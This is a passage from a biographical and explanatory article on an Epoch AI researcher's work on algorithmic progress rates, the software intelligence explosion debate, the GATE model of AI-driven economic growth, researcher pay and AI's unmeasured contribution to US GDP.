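To measure software progress, the team assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for software quality. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family share the same algorithms and data and differ only in scale, which avoids much of the confusion between compute and software that Whitfill had described. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Estimates of this factor ranged from 1 to 50 across families, mostly because Llama 3.1 gave a much lower k than the others. Four models per family is little data, and the formula again assumes that gains do not depend on scale.

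None of these estimates fully captures post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Ho and Arden Berg measured the gain from training models to work through a problem in many steps before answering. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match its reasoning counterpart, o1, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Results on two mathematics benchmarks, and for Anthropic's Claude models, also suggested a roughly tenfold gain. In the Claude comparison, reasoning training and longer thinking at the time of use contributed about equally. These are one-time gains on tests with checkable answers, and the pairing of models was partly guesswork.

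Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got higher estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he took each capability level, tracked the least training compute that had reached it, and fitted a line through the record-setting models. The median line gave 16-fold a year, and his preferred weighting gave 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, he expected about 20-fold over the next year. Ho was wary of such lines because each rests on a handful of models. In an extreme case, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute, which would imply an annual rate of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

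His own best guess in the Epoch AI essay was about tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He thought it was no coincidence that different methods were all consistent with rapid progress, but he called the evidence shoddy. His central estimate had risen from threefold to tenfold because of newer models and post-training, although the criticisms had made him less confident in what it measured.

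In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimated a much lower rate of 1.6-fold a year. He used records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Model size and data are fixed, so contestants can improve only the architecture and the training procedure. His figure therefore excludes better data, post-training and any gain that appears only at large scale, all of which Ho's tenfold estimate includes. Adding better data and better use of it raised Gundlach's figure to about 2.2-fold. He doubted that data quality explained most progress in general, because GPT-2's developers had also repeated the same text many times and probably chosen an inefficient dataset size. He found the data explanation more plausible for specialized benchmarks.

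| Estimate | Compute reduction per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, as restated in 2026 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Expected for the next year, with post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues, current version | 2.1-fold | not given | Selected innovations, 2012 to 2023 |
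| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | not given | Fixed data and model size, 2019 to 2026 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |

The higher rate also changed Ho's view of Cotra's biological anchors model. Following the blogger Scott Alexander, he now thought its median of around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress. A rough calculation, which ignores her ceiling on efficiency gains, supports this. If software progress is threefold a year and her other trends are unchanged, closing the gap to her middle estimate takes about 13 years from 2022 instead of 25.

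### The returns to software research

How fast software improves, and why, also affects the chance of a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research improve AI software ever faster. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a detailed case that this could happen in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in six weeks, and slows down if it takes six, which they finish in three months. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling, the pace stays the same.

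It corresponds to a return to research, r, of 1, the same threshold as in *Estimating Idea Production*. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson relied on Epoch's central estimates for five fields: the earlier ones for computer vision and chess, plus 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming. Only chess fell below 1. They also argued that efficiency figures miss new capabilities, so the true returns could be higher. Even at an r of 0.7, if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

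They took two obstacles seriously: a fixed supply of chips limits the number of experiments, and each new model takes months to train. They replied that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute and finish sooner, so both constraints could loosen as software improves.

By November 2025 Ho was working on the question with Whitfill. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they also got central estimates of r above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models when they used the number of published papers to measure research effort. But research needs compute as well as researchers, and automation multiplies only the researchers. From the spending of AI companies, they estimated that compute supplies about two thirds of the research input. If compute stops growing, r falls to a third of its value, which puts all their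 estimates below 1. That calculation assumes extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute, and the data behind it are weak. They therefore called for experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they invent.

In February 2026 Ho added two corrections, one that would raise the existing estimates of r for language models and one that would lower them. The estimates assumed software progress of about threefold a year. Ho wrote that a tenfold rate would raise them several-fold, but if research effort is unchanged the increase is closer to twofold, because tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold growth is 1.6. The second correction applies if much past progress came from using scale-dependent innovations in ever larger training runs. In that case, the estimates attribute to researchers gains that required more training compute,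 and automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat those gains.

Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought before studying the question, though he did not rule it out. Automated researchers might find innovations that work without more compute, or improve data by building better training environments. A reader commented on Epoch AI's newsletter that companies would already have spent tens of billions of dollars on such environments by then, leaving less to gain. Ho gave about a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year, which would take five years at the rate he had estimated.

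Davidson is more confident of a large acceleration. In the follow-up paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), he gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of total AI progress would be compressed into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. If compute grows fourfold a year and software tenfold, three years of total progress is a factor of 64,000, not far below Ho's threshold of 100,000. Davidson and Eth assume slower software progress, which makes their three-year threshold easier to reach, but they and Ho still disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow research.

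Ho's later remarks fit the same view. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, April 2026), he argued that scale-dependent innovations favour the companies with the most compute, and that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it. He described AI's speed-up of AI research at the time as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Epoch AI's list of his publications through October 2026 includes no later estimate of the rate of software progress. In July, his colleague Phil Trammell raised a further obstacle in a report for Epoch AI: even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results.

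## Economics, the newsletter and his present role, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Epoch released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which simulates how AI automation could change the world economy. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations and each contributor's role. Ho is one of the paper's six core contributors. Ege Erdil started the project and built the first prototype, while Ho, who did not lead the project, helped set the parameter values, refine the model and gather outside feedback. The model also draws on Ho's earlier papers on algorithmic progress, the returns to research and the physical limits of chips.

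### How GATE works

In GATE, investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

Money can go into chips, chip research or software research. If a dollar of new hardware provides H operations per year, and software makes each operation worth S effective ones, then a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars. For an H100 chip, H is about 10¹⁸. Research raises H and S according to the Jones equation from *Estimating Idea Production*, with spending in place of research effort. Progress slows as H and S approach their ceilings. Unlike better hardware, better software also improves the chips already in use.

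Several factors slow the build-up. Chips lose about 30% of their capacity a year, and the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with its speed. Waste heat also limits usable computation to 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. The team calculated this limit by multiplying the chip efficiency limit from Ho's 2023 paper by 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth in a year.

The next step turns compute into automation:

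share of tasks AI can do = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ)/Δ

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, T is the amount needed to automate every task, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. Automation begins to spread when C is Δ orders of magnitude below T. The share stays at f₀ until C reaches that point, and is 100% once C exceeds T. If Δ is 8, a training run 10,000 times smaller than T automates half of the tasks that remained at the start. Using more compute to run a model can partly replace training compute. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times more compute to run the model has the same effect as making the training run 10 times larger.

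Compute that does not go into training runs "digital workers". The model counts them by asking how many people would be needed to do the same amount of a task. It then combines human and digital workers across all tasks:

effective labour = (∫ Lᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Lᵢ is the number of workers of both kinds on task i. Because ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, so even a large amount of work on one cannot make up for a shortage on another. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect.

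Despite this drag, the formula allows large gains at the default ρ of −0.65. If digital workers were unlimited on 30% of tasks and all human workers moved to the other 70%, effective labour would rise to about 2.5 times its previous level. At 50% of tasks, it would rise nearly sixfold. An economy that made such a change in a few years would grow very fast, long before AI could do every task.

Effective labour, capital and a fixed resource such as land together produce output. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption and investment to maximise a typical household's welfare over time.

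### What the model predicted

Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), projected growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Even with cautious assumptions about research, it projected that the world economy could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

Ho wrote about these results with Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). They reported that annual growth could exceed 20% once AI had automated 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth, above 30% a year, required AI to automate 50 to 70% of tasks. They found the default simulation far too aggressive to be plausible, because it projected 23% growth in the world economy in 2027.

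So they changed three assumptions to slow the modelled growth. They cut the perceived returns to research tenfold, because companies capture only part of the benefit of what they discover. They also assumed that investors were unsure whether AI could ever do more than 30% of tasks, and that workers couldn't change jobs when AI took over their task. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the last century, and it still became explosive around full automation.

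The investment figures are harder to believe. GATE's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the amount announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho said the figure was so high because the potential returns were large, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. They could not fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. Investor uncertainty and the lower returns to research together reduced the model's initial AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. They took the gap as some evidence that the world was investing too little, though it is at least as good a reason to doubt the model. They added that AI's harms also had to be weighed.

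The GATE paper lists many omissions. The model has no separate role for data, although Ho had co-written a study of whether data would run out. It treats all software progress as one number, so it does not distinguish between doing old tasks more efficiently and doing new ones. It leaves out wages, interest rates and competition between companies, and no new kinds of work appear as old ones disappear. It also assumes that digital workers can do physical jobs without robots. Other omissions make the model too cautious. For example, AI does not speed up research outside AI, and the usual kind of software intelligence explosion cannot happen. Epoch AI tells users to treat the results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions.

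Potlogea and Ho concluded that nobody can justifiably be almost certain that explosive growth will or won't happen. They were more puzzled by the confident sceptics, including economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 2% to US GDP in ten years. They were somewhat reassured that critics attacked GATE from both sides, but errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. The model also assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, so a sceptic who rejects that assumption can accept all the simulations and still expect ordinary growth.

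### Departures and new colleagues

Less than a month after GATE's release, three of its core contributors announced a company that would try to bring about such automation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said in *Mechanize, Inc* that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, and put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho used much the same reasoning two months later to explain GATE's investment figures.

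Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch by then. Besiroglu and Erdil, Ho's two closest collaborators, were also leaving, though Fortune reported that they planned to stay "for another month or so". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor for moving from a watchdog to a company that would speed up automation.

Epoch became an independent nonprofit in early 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reported in January that Jaime Sevilla is its director and sits on its board with Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose forecasting models Ho had explained in 2022. Sevilla still does research. Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* lists two 2025 pieces he wrote with Ho and others, one on why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and one on how many digital workers OpenAI could run. Pablo Villalobos's current role is unclear. He has no byline in Epoch's newsletter between late May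 and early October 2026.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's Insights team, has become Ho's most frequent co-author. Denain co-wrote four of the ten items that Epoch AI lists for Ho between April and October 2026. The economist Phil Trammell and Cheryl Wu each co-wrote two, and Ho wrote two alone.

Seven of the ten are newsletter posts. The newsletter, Gradient Updates, grew from about four issues in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Its weekly posts are shorter and more opinionated than Epoch's reports. Ho's subjects in 2026 ranged from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to ways of sharing wealth after AI has replaced most labour.

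He also interviews colleagues for Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. In May 2026 he talked with Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski about whether AI benchmarks have a future. Trammell was a guest in October 2025, before he and Ho began publishing together, in an episode on using economics to understand artificial general intelligence. The guest that December was the economist Luis Garicano, whom Ho credits with inspiring his essay on researchers' pay.

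### Pay and progress in AI research

In *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (Epoch AI, 2026), Ho asks why a few people at the leading AI companies earn more than $30 million a year when most of their colleagues earn about $1 million and a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000. He argues that a small advantage in ability could be enough to explain the gap, although the obvious explanation is that these people are vastly better.

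He uses the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea that small differences in ability become large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several lesser workers cannot replace a better one. Actors meet both conditions and truck drivers do not. An actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times the median for the job, and a truck driver at the same percentile earns 1.4 times the median.

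Ho thinks AI researchers meet them too. One improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users, and a shortage of compute limits the number of experiments. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments. A very good researcher would learn something from two of them, and a star would learn from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two. Competition between companies makes the star's small advantage even more valuable.

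This matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion. If a hundredfold difference in pay reflected a hundredfold difference in ability, AI copies of a top researcher would speed up progress far more than copies of an average one. If the pay gap comes mostly from the superstar effect, the extra benefit could be small. Ho doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely much on this point. He also has no good measure of research ability, and stars may earn more because they manage teams or know a competitor's secrets. The essay therefore shows that pay is a poor guide to ability, but not how much ability varies.

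A month later Ho, Denain and Joe Kwon proposed a way to track how much of AI research AI systems can already do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) suggests starting from a list of what researchers do, whereas forecasters usually extend trends in things that are easy to measure, such as compute or the length of tasks AI can complete. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its entry for computer scientists lists tasks too vague to help, such as analysing problems that involve hardware and software.

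The three authors divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories, following the research cycle, and then into more than sixty tasks. The category for running experiments and models includes watching a training run for faults and keeping large groups of chips working. They split a task if two parts of it seemed likely to be automated at very different times. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and a 4 means it completes most of the task while a person supervises.

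The authors describe the ratings as quite subjective, so the list is mainly a proposal for measurement. It could be used to survey researchers or to sort records of how companies use AI internally. A rising average would still be hard to interpret, because nobody knows which tasks matter most for an intelligence explosion. Future AI systems might also do research in ways that make some human tasks unnecessary, such as writing memos for colleagues. In October the authors' colleagues David Owen and Lynette Bye considered whether AI could automate AI research yet, and Epoch AI published their answer, "Not yet".

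### Missing GDP and Chinese revenue

Ho's two reports from the second half of 2026 deal with money that AI already earns. In Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), he, Isabel Juniewicz, Daniel Carey and Trammell examined why American investment in computing equipment had little visible effect on GDP, even though it had nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year. The usual explanation is that companies import most of the equipment, and imports do not count towards GDP. Ho and his co-authors found that this explanation leaves out the American share of the value of those imports.

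Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign companies to make them and sells them abroad to server manufacturers, which sell the finished servers to American data centres. Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the data centre pays $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value. GDP equals domestic spending plus exports minus imports, so these sales should add $50,000 + $30,000 − $50,000, or $30,000. But the statistics record no export, because no chip leaves the United States and no foreign company pays for the design. Measured GDP therefore rises by $50,000 − $50,000, or zero, and omits the $30,000 that Nvidia added.

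The team checked every export category where the money might plausibly appear and did not find it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the statistics, confirmed that it lacks the data to record such sales. Apple does not cause the same problem, because it usually adds its profit after an iPhone enters the United States, or brings foreign profit home as a recorded payment for intellectual property. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's profit out of its GDP, so the money is missing from world GDP as well.

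The authors used Nvidia's American operating profit as a stand-in for the missing value and estimated that official figures had understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year, a large amount compared with the 1.5% growth recorded for the latest quarter. The stand-in is imperfect, and they could not tell whether it makes the estimate too high or too low. Their projection of almost two points by the end of 2028 is much less certain, because it assumes that Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. New international guidelines from 2025 would count the sales as exports, but the bureau took five years to adopt the previous set.

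In October, Wu and Ho estimated in "How do Chinese AI companies make money?" that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Epoch AI summary divides this income into consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirect earnings through cloud computing and advertising. Indirect earnings are probably the hardest to attribute to AI, since the companies would sell some cloud services and advertising without it. The low total supports Ho's argument in "Keeping up with the GPTs" that companies with the most compute have an advantage, because revenue helps pay for compute.

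Ho was described as a researcher in the author note on the June 2026 essay about tracking AI research, and by 1 December his staff page listed him as a senior researcher. His stated aim, a more rigorous understanding of future AI and its effects on society, was the same as in June 2025.
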